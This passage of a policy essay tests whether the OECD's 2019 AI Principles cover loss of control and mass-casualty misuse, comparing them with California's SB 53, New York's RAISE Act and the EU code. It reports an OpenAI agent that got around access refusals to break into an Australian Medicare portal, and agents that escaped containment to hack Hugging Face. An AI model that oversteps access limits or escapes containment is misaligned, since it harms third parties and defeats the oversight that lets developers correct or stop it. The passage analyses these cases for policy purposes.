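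The agent did something its developer did not want, but none of these accounts describes it resisting correction or shutdown, so this was not loss of control in the full sense. OpenAI seems not to have known there was anything to correct. The 2019 text should therefore cover this case more easily than one in which a system resists. Its definition of an AI system, for example, fits because people had set the objective and the agent chose only the means.

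| Words in the 2019 text | Do they fit the case? | What they would have required beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| "throughout their entire lifecycle" | Yes, training and evaluation are included | Safety precautions for internal agents as well as released ones |
| "normal use, foreseeable use or misuse" | Probably, if an internal run counts as use | Planning for what an agent might do when a website refuses it access |
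| "function appropriately" | Yes, breaking in is not an appropriate way to do research | Tests of whether the agent respects access limits |
| "unreasonable safety risk" | Doubtful, as there was no known physical danger | Nothing definite |
| "capacity for human determination" | Partly, depending on the context | A point at which a person could stop the agent or let it continue |
| Retirement during operation | No, if the agent was still in training or evaluation | Nothing |

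The 2019 wording covers loss of control mainly through the phrase "function appropriately." If OpenAI had applied that phrase strictly, it would have checked how the agent reacted to a refusal before giving it access to live websites. The word "foreseeable" also supports this reading, because the experts at the OECD's 2022 workshop had already warned about models that act through the internet.

The words "robust" and "secure" fit less well than they seem to. Security in the companion report is mostly about people who attack AI systems or use AI to attack others. In this case the AI system was the intruder, and the accounts mention no person who wanted it to break in. A duty to make the agent secure would have protected it from hackers, not the portal from the agent. As for robustness, a series of access blocks is arguably an adverse condition, and the agent was alarmingly good at overcoming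 it. (The duty to manage risks, which mentions digital security by name, is a better fit.)

Principle 1.2(b) might have made a difference when the agent failed at the first health body, which was a natural point for a person to step in before the agent tried a second target. OpenAI could reply that such a check was not "appropriate to the context", since no staff could approve every step in billions of runs. That is a fair objection to human approval, but not to an automatic halt when an agent starts working around a refusal. However, the 2019 text does not require an automatic halt, so the company could have skipped it without clearly departing from the principle.

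The general wording would thus have supported several sensible precautions while clearly requiring few of them. Australia and the United States had both adhered to the Recommendation seven years earlier. White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that OpenAI strengthened its security protocols and described new internal measures to Australian parliamentarians in October, after the breach. The breach led to a government taskforce and a rapid review in Australia, and Information Age reports that it strengthened the government's case for a dedicated AI safety law in 2027.

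### If the harm is irreversible

Australian officials could investigate the portal and repair it. If an agent had instead copied itself to machines around the world, and its developer had taken just as long to find out, there might have been no way to regain control of it.

Principle 1.4(a) applies to both events in the same words, because the governments did not distinguish reversible from irreversible harm. However, what counts as "unreasonable" differs between the two. In the companion report, the OECD weighs risks against benefits to decide how much protection is needed, and expects more where "life and liberty are at stake". On that approach, a very grave harm justifies precautions even if it is unlikely. For example, a one in 10,000 chance of an accident that kills ten million people amounts to an expected loss of 1,000 lives. A consumer regulator would probably not accept that from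 a product. If a training run carried such a risk, a strict reader of principle 1.4(a) would conclude that the developer had to stop, although the clause contains no rule about stopping.

The weak point in this argument is the probability. Regulators can estimate the danger of a car from accident records and insurance claims, but nobody has such records for a catastrophe that has never happened. If a second developer put the chance at one in a billion, the expected loss would fall to a hundredth of a life, and the same training run would look reasonable. The OECD also advises organisations to consider their own goals and the potential benefits when they choose how to reduce a risk. A developer that expects large benefits could use that advice to justify continuing.

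The usual ways of correcting a mistake also fail when the harm is irreversible. Under the lifecycle, people who notice a problem during operation return to an earlier phase or retire the system, but this requires a system that they can still retire. Under product liability, the producer compensates the victims, but a company responsible for a disaster that killed millions would probably go bankrupt long before it had compensated the survivors.

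The OECD came close to this problem in its discussion of transparency. It noted that statistics on a system's performance are a suitable check when "it is acceptable to wait to see negative outcomes". When waiting is not acceptable, ruling out a bad outcome in advance requires a theoretical guarantee, meaning a proof that the outcome cannot happen. The OECD considered such guarantees workable for the game of Go but poorly suited to most real-world settings. The open internet is one of those settings, so the developer of an agent with access to it can neither wait for evidence of an irreversible harm nor prove that the agent is safe. The cautious course would be to keep the agent off the internet, or to stop training it, until there is better evidence that people can control it. A developer could reach that conclusion from the word "unreasonable", but one that carried on would not clearly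 be in breach of the principle.

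## Could the 2019 wording cover misuse that causes mass casualties?

The 2019 text mentions misuse explicitly, but not loss of control. Principle 1.4(a) applies in conditions of "foreseeable use or misuse", and a terrorist who asks a model for help with a pathogen is misusing it in any ordinary sense. But the OECD's safety standard comes from consumer product law, where a typical example of misuse is a customer standing on a chair to change a light bulb.

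The 2019 wording is broad enough to cover deliberate mass killing, and the case for reading it that way has grown stronger since developers began testing their models for this danger. But the OECD did not explain it that way in 2019. The text also contains little about whether to publish a dangerous model for anyone to copy, which may be a developer's most important decision.

### What counts as foreseeable misuse

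The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Consumer Product Safety* (2020) uses nearly the same phrase for ordinary goods. Under it, businesses should not supply products that pose "an unreasonable risk" to consumers in "reasonably normal or foreseeable use or misuse". The AI text, by contrast, names no class of victims, so a stranger infected on a train counts as much as a paying customer.

Neither text defines foreseeable misuse. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC (2021) describe it fairly precisely for writers of product standards in *Basic elements for a common understanding of use conditions in standards*. Misuse is reasonably foreseeable if it departs from the manufacturer's instructions but results from "lawful and readily predictable human behavior". The user may do it on purpose, as with the chair, but acts in good faith. CEN and CENELEC class everything else as "abuse",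 including any use the user knows to be unlawful. Manufacturers and standards writers generally do not need to consider abuse.

That account excludes determined attackers, even when their attacks are predictable. A knife maker, for example, has to worry about a handle that slips, but not about a customer who stabs someone. If the 2019 text was meant in this sense, principle 1.4(a) does not cover mass-casualty misuse.

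There is good reason to doubt that the narrow meaning settles the matter. CEN and CENELEC wrote two years after the OECD, for Europe only, and they acknowledge that industries understand these terms differently. The Institute for Standardization of Serbia defines *reasonably foreseeable misuse* without requiring that the behaviour be lawful. The misuse need only be something that "can result from readily predictable human behaviour". This could include criminal misuse, since crime is predictable enough that people fit locks to their doors to prevent it.

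CEN and CENELEC also make an exception for security, where standards writers do consider abuse because security measures have to work against people who intend harm. Under principle 1.4(a), systems should be both "secure" and "safe", and the same list of conditions applies to both. It would therefore be odd if "misuse" covered criminal acts only when applied to security.

The OECD's later explanation of the principle tends to support the wider meaning. On its web page about principle 1.4, the OECD advises AI actors to protect against foreseeable misuse and uses the system wasn't designed for, and it counts risks to "physical security" among the unreasonable safety risks. But the page now accompanies the 2024 wording, so it is weaker evidence of what governments meant in 2019. In the 2024 revision, the OECD also added "intentional misuse" to a different principle, which could mean either that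 the original wording left it out or that governments wanted to make the point clearer.

On balance, the wider reading is better, but a developer could cite considerable product-safety practice to defend the narrow one.

### What the companion report says about malicious use

The OECD expected malicious use of AI to become more common as the technology became cheaper and easier to obtain. In the companion report, it warned of "more sophisticated attacks of potentially larger magnitude". This warning is part of a discussion of digital security, although the phrase alone could describe mass-casualty misuse. The examples all involve computers. Attackers might corrupt the data that an AI system learns from, design malicious code that security software cannot recognise, or automate spear phishing (sending fraudulent messages tailored to one victim).

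The OECD drew on a broader work, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Bryson and colleagues, 2018), which examined threats in the digital, physical and political domains. The Future of Life Institute's summary (2018) gives drone attacks as an example of a physical threat and targeted propaganda as a political one. Brundage and colleagues urged AI researchers to take the possibility of misuse seriously and to warn others when they could foresee harmful applications. Jack Clark of OpenAI, one of the paper's 26 authors, joined the OECD's expert group later in 2018.

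The OECD borrowed the paper's general argument that AI would expand existing threats, introduce new ones and change their character, and applied it to digital security. Material related to the other two domains appears elsewhere in the book but is presented differently.

| Domain | Examples from Brundage and colleagues | Treatment in the companion report |
|---|---|---|
| Digital | Cyberattacks | The main discussion of malicious use |
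| Physical | Attacks with drones and other machines | Hackers who take over cars or appliances; cameras that use AI to detect fights and protect the public |
| Political | Surveillance, targeted propaganda, manipulated videos | Use of AI to find dissidents or restrict free expression, as a human rights problem |

The OECD's definition of digital security does not obviously cover biological weapons. In a note to its chapter on AI applications, the OECD defines digital security as managing the economic and social risks of breaches in the "availability, integrity and confidentiality" of data and information technology. Someone who plans a biological attack with a chatbot's help need not cause any such breach. They may be a paying subscriber who uses the chatbot without taking it offline or exposing its private data.

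The book's discussion of scale does not help much either, because it is about many small harms. The OECD advises policymakers to consider the total harm from a system as well as the harm to each person. Its example is a small set of AI tools that many lenders, insurers and employers use, so that one error causes setbacks for a great many people. The reasoning is sensible, and it also supports special care over a single very large harm, since if many minor setbacks together justify requiring a more robust system, thousands of deaths surely do too.

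None of this shows that the OECD meant to exclude biological attacks. It took malicious use seriously, cited the leading work on the subject and chose to write about the part that fell under its existing digital security programme. Governments then adopted a principle that used the word "misuse" without limiting it to computers.

### Military and state use

The attacker might also be a state, but the OECD has no evident mandate for defence. The OECD's *Text of the Convention on the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development* (1960) lists its aims as economic growth, employment, rising living standards and world trade. The members believed that wider co-operation would contribute to peaceful relations among peoples, but they gave the organisation no task concerning armed forces or weapons. In the companion report, the OECD acknowledges that public spending on AI for defence is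 important but excludes it from the report's scope.

The principles contain no such exclusion. JD Supra's *AI Watch*, a tracker of AI rules for lawyers, notes that neither the Recommendation nor its definition of AI actors is limited to particular sectors. An army, police force or intelligence agency that deploys an AI system therefore fits the definition. Under principle 1.2(a), each should respect the rule of law and human rights, and no lawful purpose would excuse deliberately killing civilians.

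This reading is safe for police and domestic security, because the OECD discusses both in the companion report and suggests that the public may expect more accountability from them than from private firms. It is much weaker for military use. Governments usually negotiate limits on weapons in other forums with defence officials present, and the OECD's expert group included no defence officials. The 42 original adherents probably didn't think they were accepting a rule about their armed forces through a committee on the digital economy.

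This uncertainty matters less for biological weapons than for other military uses of AI. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which is binding, already forbids its parties to develop or stockpile such weapons by any method, including with AI, so a non-binding principle would add little. There is no comparable ban on military cyber operations, so the 2019 text would add more, if it applied, when a state used AI to attack another country's power grid.

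### A model that could help make a biological weapon

Suppose a company trains a general-purpose model with a good knowledge of biology. In testing, the model gives advice that might help someone without specialist training make a biological weapon. A second company wants to offer the model through its own app, and one of the app's future users intends to kill as many people as possible.

The developer is an AI actor, and its duty to manage risks under principle 1.4(c) begins before release. It could remove dangerous material from the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, or delay the release. The company with the app is also an AI actor, because it deploys the model. It can watch for suspicious patterns of questions, close accounts, and give the most sensitive answers only to biologists whose identity it has checked.

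The OECD made this duty depend on an actor's role, the context and its "ability to act", but the text has no rule for dividing the work between the developer and the app company. The developer could reasonably say that only the app company sees the conversations, and the app company could reasonably reply that only the developer knows what the model can do. It would make sense for them to settle this by contract before release.

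It is less clear whether the wording covers users. Someone who types questions into another company's app may not play an "active role" in the lifecycle, and is probably only a stakeholder, the OECD's wider term for anyone involved in or affected by AI. Someone who runs the model on their own computer is operating it, and is therefore an AI actor who should respect human rights. The distinction makes little practical difference, because an OECD recommendation will not stop someone who is planning a mass murder, so criminal law has to deal with users. The 2019 text can still usefully address the companies.

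On the wider reading of "misuse", the 2019 wording meets all three conditions for covering misuse that causes mass casualties, and it meets them more directly than it does for loss of control.

#### Does the system "function appropriately"?

A critic might object that the model in this example is working as designed, because it gives an accurate, useful answer to the question. If the clause is about defects, it would not cover this case.

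The wording of principle 1.4(a) counts against this objection. Under the principle, systems should function appropriately even in conditions of misuse. The word "misuse" would add nothing if obeying the person who misuses a system were always appropriate. The principle also joins two requirements with "and", so a system that functions appropriately must still not pose an unreasonable safety risk. A model that gives a mass murderer effective advice fails the second requirement even if it meets the first.

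The objection identifies a real difference between AI models and consumer goods. A product-safety engineer looks for a fault and repairs it, but a model's useful and dangerous abilities may be the same, because a researcher developing a vaccine asks some of the same questions as an attacker. The developer cannot fix this without making the model less helpful to some honest users. How much help to give up is a matter of judgment, and the clause offers only the word "unreasonable" as a guide.

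#### If the weights are public

But if the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training, which a computer needs to run it), anyone with suitable hardware can use the model without the developer's app or filters, and without the developer knowing. People can also retrain a copy so that it no longer refuses dangerous requests.

Under the 2019 text, everyone who runs a copy of an AI system becomes an AI actor responsible for operation and monitoring. So does a volunteer in any country who posts a modified version online, because the definition has no territorial limit, according to JD Supra. The developer remains an AI actor but has lost most of its ability to act, because it cannot correct or retire copies on other people's machines. The duty to manage risks depends on that ability, so giving it up would reduce the developer's duty.

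A careful reading can avoid that perverse result. The decision to publish belongs to the deployment phase, when the developer still has full control. Its duty to manage risk should therefore be strongest then, and the developer should take into account that publication cannot be reversed. It should give no weight in its assessment to safeguards that depend on its own servers, because they will not work after publication.

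The 2019 text does not explicitly cover misuse that causes mass casualties, and parts of it weigh against that reading. Its definition of "AI knowledge" includes "models", and Section 2 recommends that governments foster the sharing of AI knowledge "as appropriate". Publishing model weights is a very effective way to do that. The text asks that data sharing be "safe, fair, legal and ethical", but attaches no such condition to sharing models. This emphasis was reasonable in 2019, because open tools had helped small companies and universities, and the governments were worried that a few countries and firms would keep the benefits of AI to themselves. The words "as appropriate" leave room to withhold a dangerous model, but a government would have to supply its own reasons for doing so.

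### How real is the risk?

When governments adopted the principles, general-purpose models that could give useful advice on biological weapons were speculative, but they no longer are. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes models that can provide expert-level laboratory instructions. According to the report, several developers released models with additional safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

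In May 2025, Anthropic applied stronger protections to Claude Opus 4, although it had not concluded that the model had crossed its threshold for them. The protections included filters that block dangerous conversations about biological weapons and tighter security for the model's weights. In a small trial, the company had asked people to write plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who could use the model scored 63% on average, against 25% for those who had only the internet. OpenAI took similar precautions with ChatGPT agent in July 2025, while saying that it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

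Filters of this kind work fairly well, though not perfectly. In tests that Anthropic published in early 2025, they cut the share of attempts that tricked a model into answering forbidden questions from 86% to 4.4%. But when the research group Epoch AI surveyed 375 of the more specialised AI models that biologists use, it found safeguards in only 3%.

Sceptics have serious arguments about the size of the danger. Writing a good plan is much easier than carrying it out, because laboratory work requires equipment, materials and practical skill that a person cannot acquire by reading. In the early 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but its attempts at biological attack failed. It later killed more than a dozen people with a chemical weapon, the nerve agent sarin. The companies' statements are also weaker than they sound, because a company can be unable to rule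 out a risk without having evidence for it.

The sceptics' best experiment comes from the research group Active Site, which tested 153 novices in a real laboratory in mid-2025. It randomly assigned them to use AI models or the internet alone for a series of tasks typical of virus research. About 5% of the AI group completed the core series, compared with about 7% of the internet group, a difference well within chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but not by enough to be sure that the models had helped. This experiment should count for more than a test of written plans because it measured what people could do in practice. It is weaker evidence about trained biologists, who already have the practical skills, and about the considerably more capable models released since.

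The dispute matters more to whether a risk is "unreasonable" under principle 1.4(a) than to whether misuse is "foreseeable". A developer that has tested its model for help with biological weapons and then added safeguards can hardly call such misuse unforeseeable, however unlikely it thinks the misuse is. "Foreseeable" therefore covers more today than it did in 2019, although the word itself has not changed. Whether the risk is "unreasonable" is still open to argument, and if the sceptics are right, light safeguards may be enough for many models. Acting on that view is less risky for a company that keeps its model on its own servers, because it can tighten the safeguards if new evidence contradicts the sceptics, which a company cannot do once it has published the weights.

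## What could the accountability clauses require of a developer?

To avoid "unreasonable" risk, a developer must first find out how large the risk is, and three clauses of the 2019 text concern that work. AI actors should ensure traceability (principle 1.4(b)), manage risk systematically (1.4(c)) and be accountable for the "proper functioning" of their systems (1.5). (The OECD moved the first two clauses into principle 1.5 in 2024.)

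A conscientious developer could use these clauses to set up a demanding routine, with good records, tests at every stage and a named person responsible for each release. But the clauses contain no thresholds, deadlines or penalties. The methods the OECD suggested for applying them also depend heavily on observing harm, which works for common harms but not for a disaster that has never happened.

### Traceability, risk management and accountability

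Traceability covers the "datasets, processes and decisions" of a system's whole lifecycle, so that people can analyse what the system did and answer inquiries about it. For a large model, a developer would record the training data, the test results and the reasons for the release. Human decisions are easier to record than the reasons for a model's outputs. The OECD's companion report describes neural networks as mathematical relationships that even the people who train them may find hard to understand, so a complete log may show what a model did but not why.

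Principle 1.4(b) does not specify who may inquire, how long records must be kept or how soon anyone must act on them. OpenAI's records were good enough to reconstruct the Medicare portal breach, but the clause does not prohibit the company's long delay in telling the agency responsible.

Principle 1.4(c) is the broadest of the three clauses. Under it, AI actors should manage risk continuously and in each phase of the AI system's lifecycle. The risks "include" privacy, digital security, safety and bias, so the list is open. A catastrophe also fits under "safety".

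Under OECD principle 1.5, AI actors are accountable for their systems and for respecting the other principles. The OECD explains accountability in the companion report as the ability to place responsibility on the right organisation or person. Accountability mechanisms should identify who is responsible for a decision, allow people to challenge it afterwards, and correct it before anyone acts on it, which is the only one of the three that could prevent a disaster.

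Each clause has qualifiers, and the OECD did not use the same ones throughout.

| Qualifier | Where it applies | How it narrows the duty |
|---|---|---|
| Role | 1.4(c) and 1.5 | A company answers only for its own part of the work |
| Context | All three clauses | Low-stakes uses need less care |
| Ability to act | 1.4(c) | A company need not manage what it cannot affect |
| State of the art | 1.4(b) and 1.5 | A company need not do what nobody yet knows how to do |

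The qualifier about roles lets each company say that another is responsible, as in the example of the biology model. Unlike the later Bletchley Declaration, the 2019 text does not single out the makers of the most capable models. Context should favour caution where many lives are at stake. The OECD's example of a low-risk use is a restaurant recommendation, which it thinks a machine could make alone. But a general-purpose model has no single context. The same model may recommend restaurants and answer questions about viruses, and its developer has to decide which use sets the standard.

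The phrase "state of the art" limits principle 1.5 to existing methods, just as it limits the duty on human determination. Principle 1.4(c) does not contain the phrase and is limited instead by the developer's ability to act. Before release, a developer can always choose not to release the model. A strict reader could therefore argue that a developer who cannot reduce a grave risk by technical means should not release it.

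### The six risk-management steps

The 2019 text does not explain what a "systematic risk management approach" is. In the companion report, the OECD gives six steps, whose relevance varies with the phase of the lifecycle:

1. Define the system's objectives, functions or properties in context.
2. Identify the people and organisations involved, including those it affects indirectly.
3. Assess the potential benefits and risks for them.
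4. Choose ways to reduce each risk that are in proportion to it.
5. Put those measures into practice.
6. Monitor and evaluate the results, and feed them back into the process.

This routine is useful for an agent with internet access. At the second step, the developer would have to include third-party website owners among those affected. At the third, it would ask what the agent might do to them, and at the fourth, it might restrict the agent to a list of approved sites. None of the steps requires the developer to decide whether to go ahead. A developer could treat cancelling the project as a way to reduce risk, but the OECD did not say when a developer should cancel.

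The OECD advises weighing a system's potential harm against the cost of building in transparency and accountability when deciding how much effort these steps deserve. Its discussion of cost is mostly about explanations, which can be expensive to design, may put small companies at a disadvantage, and sometimes make a system less accurate. A doctor might reasonably prefer an accurate diagnosis from an opaque model to a less accurate one with clear reasons.

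That is good advice for ordinary products. It should favour precaution even more strongly for catastrophic risk, because the burden of keeping records is tiny compared with millions of deaths. But the developer is the one weighing that burden against the harm, and it gets much of the benefit from a successful model, while strangers would suffer most of the harm from a disaster.

### Many small harms and one very large one

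The OECD's passage on aggregate harm gives the example of one error that spreads through many lenders and insurers. Such harm is easy to measure once someone looks for it. Suppose lenders run ten million applications a year through one system and it wrongly refuses 1% of them, or 100,000. A regulator who compared similar applicants could find the pattern within weeks. The OECD recommends statistical evidence for this kind of problem because it can reveal "widespread but low-risk harms that only become apparent in aggregate".

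A rare disaster has the opposite pattern. Suppose an AI system has the earlier, illustrative 1-in-10,000 chance of killing ten million people each year. Its expected toll is the same as that of a product that kills 1,000 people a year in separate accidents. Investigators would notice the product in its first year. The AI system would have about a 99% chance of causing no deaths for a century, and until a disaster happened, its developer could truthfully report a perfect safety record every year.

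The developer would learn very little from a perfect record. If the true risk were ten times greater, at 1 in 1,000 a year, the system would still have a 99% chance of getting through its first decade without a disaster. To be 95% confident from experience alone that the yearly risk was below 1 in 10,000, the developer would need about 30,000 years without a disaster. Monitoring, the sixth step, therefore provides almost no information about this risk, and the developer has to rely on the estimate made at the third step.

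Developers can improve that estimate without waiting for deaths. The companion report describes how developers of driverless cars simulate events that are too rare or dangerous to observe, such as a child running into the road. Google's cars covered more than 4.8 million simulated kilometres a day. AI developers can similarly test whether a model helps with weapons or evades its operators in a simulated network, and they can study near misses. These methods are much better than counting disasters, but they are weaker than the tests for cars because the developer of a new model may not know which failure to simulate, whereas engineers already know that children run into roads.

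### When the damage exceeds the developer's wealth

A developer might be careful anyway if it expected to pay for any disaster it caused. The 2019 text does not mention legal liability. In the companion report, the OECD lists strict liability, liability for fault and insurance as options for governments, and notes that the opacity of some AI systems complicates the choice. The report does not discuss harm too large for anyone to pay for.

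In another illustrative case, a firm worth $1 trillion runs a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. (This is a low figure for ten million deaths, at only $1 million each.) The expected damage to society is $1 billion a year, but the firm can lose no more than the $1 trillion it is worth, so its own expected loss is $100 million a year. If the firm could remove the danger for $500 million a year, doing so would benefit society but cost shareholders more than it saved them.

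The legal economist Steven Shavell analysed this gap in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A party that cannot pay in full for the harm it might do has too little reason to prevent it. Small firms that handle dangerous chemicals are a familiar example, but the problem applies even to the richest companies if the disaster is large enough.

Compulsory insurance is the usual remedy. An insurer that might have to pay will inspect the developer and charge more for risky conduct, so the developer bears some of the cost before anything goes wrong. The companion report mentions a similar idea for driverless cars, basing insurance on a risk assessment of each vehicle. However, no insurer could pay $10 trillion either, and insurers usually set prices from past claims. The United States faced a milder version of this problem with nuclear power. The Price-Anderson Act, first passed in 1957, requires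 reactor operators to carry insurance but caps what the industry has to pay. Insurance therefore makes developers more careful about damage up to the policy limit but does little about damage above it.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposes a more ambitious remedy in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Courts would award punitive damages, meaning damages beyond the victim's loss, in smaller cases where the developer had also risked a disaster too large to compensate. If, in the illustrative case, a smaller accident of this kind had a 1-in-100 chance of happening each year, punitive damages of $100 billion per accident would add $1 billion a year to the firm's expected costs. That would match society's expected loss, and the firm could afford to pay the damages.

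This solves the arithmetic, but it would be hard to put into practice. A court would have to estimate the probability of a disaster that did not occur. The US Supreme Court held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional, and an accident that did $1 million of damage would need an award 100,000 times that amount. The approach also fails if the first serious accident is the catastrophe. Still, it would give developers a strong financial reason to take warning signs seriously, which principle 1.5 does not.

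Shavell concluded in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) that governments have a stronger case for setting safety rules in advance when those who cause harm may be unable to pay for it.

### Laws with thresholds and deadlines

Several governments have now set such rules for frontier AI. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, includes a numerical definition that the 2019 text lacks. According to the copy in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an online archive of AI laws, a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that does one of the following:

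- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or what would be a serious crime if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

The definition includes both mass-casualty misuse and loss of control. Large developers must publish and follow a plan for managing these risks. They must also assess the risks of using their models internally. According to Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law*, the law covers about five to eight companies.

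New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* adopted the same definition. The governor signed the original bill in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developer registration is already open, and the attorney general announced an enforcement unit in November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

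By contrast, the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show compliance with duties in the EU's AI Act that bind them whether or not they sign. The code's safety chapter covers models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes a model has if its training used more than a certain amount of computation.

| | 2019 text | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU code and AI Act |
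|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm covered | Safety and other risks, with no threshold | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion | Same as SB 53 | Four named risks, including loss of control and weapons of mass destruction, with no death toll |
| Models covered | All AI systems | Over 10²⁶ training operations | Over 10²⁶ training operations | Presumed over 10²⁵ training operations |
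| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | None | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | None | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each further violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Status in December 2026 | Non-binding, since revised | In force | Takes effect in January 2027 | Act enforceable against these developers since August 2026 |

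The main advantage of these rules is that an outsider can tell when a developer has broken one, for example by failing to report an incident within 72 hours. By contrast, almost any documented process could count as "systematic" under principle 1.4(c).

Signatories to the European code also undertake to proceed with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable under criteria they have set in advance. Letting companies choose the criteria is a serious weakness, but they must at least decide whether to proceed, a decision the OECD's six steps leave out. The bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025 went further and would have barred developers from deploying a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, but the final law has no such ban.

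#### What the thresholds miss

Precise rules also have gaps. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California decided the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The law defines four kinds of reportable incident. Two require death or bodily injury, a third requires harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and the last requires a model to deceive its developer in a way that shows increased catastrophic risk. A break-in that hurts nobody can easily fall outside all four, although near misses are among the best evidence about rare disasters. As written, the 2019 text covers such incidents better, since principle 1.4(c) applies to digital security risks of any size.

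Even with these numbers, SB 53 requires judgment, because a risk counts only if it is "foreseeable and material", which again depends heavily on the developer's own estimate. The penalties do not solve the problem of liability either. New York's $3 million fine is 0.0003% of the value of a firm worth $1 trillion. The RAISE Act creates no right for victims to sue, though it leaves their rights under other laws intact. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that California's legislators traded away liability provisions after lobbying by the technology industry. An analysis for the California State Assembly shows that an earlier draft of SB 53 would also have required outside audits from 2030, whereas the final version only requires a developer to describe how it uses third parties.

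Critics have therefore asked whether disclosure is enough. Stanford Law School's *California's “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) compares SB 53 with ten governance principles and finds only partial or vague alignment. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI itself asked the state to strengthen the law after the Hugging Face incident.

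In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered new safety plans, reviving parts of a tougher bill he had vetoed two years earlier (LAist, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). The resulting recommendations, summarised in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), would have the state set baseline standards, require independent testing during both training and deployment, and give officials the power to order an emergency shutdown. They are not yet law, but if California adopts them, its developers will have to maintain an off switch, a requirement that is only implicit in the 2019 text.

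### The defence of general principles

Supporters of general principles can reply that vague wording, such as "state of the art", stays useful longer than numbers. In 2019 few developers had a written plan for catastrophic risk. By 2025, California's legislature found that the major developers had already made such plans an industry best practice. A company without one would now have trouble claiming that its accountability was "consistent with the state of art", so principle 1.5, like the word "foreseeable", has come to require more over time.

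California's figure of 10²⁶ operations has no such flexibility. The legislature conceded that smaller models might pose catastrophic risks in future, and told a state department to review the definitions every year. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, warns that Congress could "lock in a standard" that falls behind the technology unless an agency has authority to adjust it. John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a study of the laws in California, New York and Illinois for the think tank AEI, argues that mandatory transparency is the right way to start because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

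Broad agreement is another advantage. Forty-two governments accepted the 2019 text within a year of the expert group's first meeting, and China, India and Russia accepted its principles through the G20. It is hard to imagine all of them agreeing to a threshold of 50 deaths, a 72-hour deadline and a fine. The OECD did not expect the principles to be sufficient. In the foreword to the companion report, its secretary-general called adopting the Recommendation a first step and promised to move "from principles to action".

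Lawmakers did build on one narrow part of the OECD's work, its definition of AI. SB 53 and the RAISE Act define an AI model as a machine-based system that varies in autonomy and can, "for explicit or implicit objectives", infer how to generate outputs that influence physical or virtual environments. This closely follows the OECD's definition as revised in 2023, as does the definition in the EU's AI Act. A shared definition lets a company work out once whether its product is AI and rely on the answer in several jurisdictions.

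There is much less evidence that legislators took the safety duties in their laws from principles 1.4 and 1.5. A frontier AI framework under SB 53 resembles the OECD's six steps, since a developer must assess risks, reduce them and review the results, but risk managers in many industries had worked that way for decades. California's legislature credited its approach to a state working group on frontier models and the companies' own voluntary plans. The general principles may have helped make such laws politically acceptable, though that is hard to prove or disprove, but the thresholds and deadlines came from other sources.

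## Did other international texts before 2023 go further?

G7 leaders issued a statement on AI in 2018. In 2019, governments discussing autonomous weapons adopted eleven guiding principles, and a group of experts chosen by the European Commission published AI ethics guidelines. UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted a Recommendation on AI in 2021. If these texts openly discussed loss of control or mass-casualty misuse, the 2019 Principles would seem to omit those risks because an economic organisation produced them.

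The other texts went further in places. The weapons negotiators mentioned terrorists, and UNESCO's members wanted a person to make the final decision when it was irreversible. But most of this wording is about who makes a decision, not about whether people can stop an AI system. Experts working for the EU and UNESCO wrote about runaway AI or "catastrophic harms" in early drafts, then cut the wording back or dropped it.

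### The G7 at Charlevoix

The G7's *Charlevoix Common Vision for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) lists twelve commitments that leaders made at a summit in Quebec. Most concern growth, skills, privacy and the inclusion of women. One is to encourage industry to address several issues, the last of which is "potential misuse". Another is to foster initiatives that offer guidance on "human intervention in AI decision-making processes".

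This is weaker than the 2019 Principles, because the leaders asked only that companies consider safety along with much else, not that AI systems be safe. It is also weaker than Japan's proposal to the G7 two years earlier, which called for human control of AI systems themselves, not just of their decisions.

### The principles on autonomous weapons

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a UN treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. Its parties have a group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons, meaning weapons that can select and attack targets without human intervention. According to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, the group agreed on ten "possible" guiding principles in 2018 and recommended dropping the word "possible" in 2019. The parties adopted the list that November, with one addition. Article 36's *Critical Commentary on the “Guiding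 Principles”* (2019), by a British organisation that campaigns on weapons, reproduces all eleven. Three bear on catastrophic risk:

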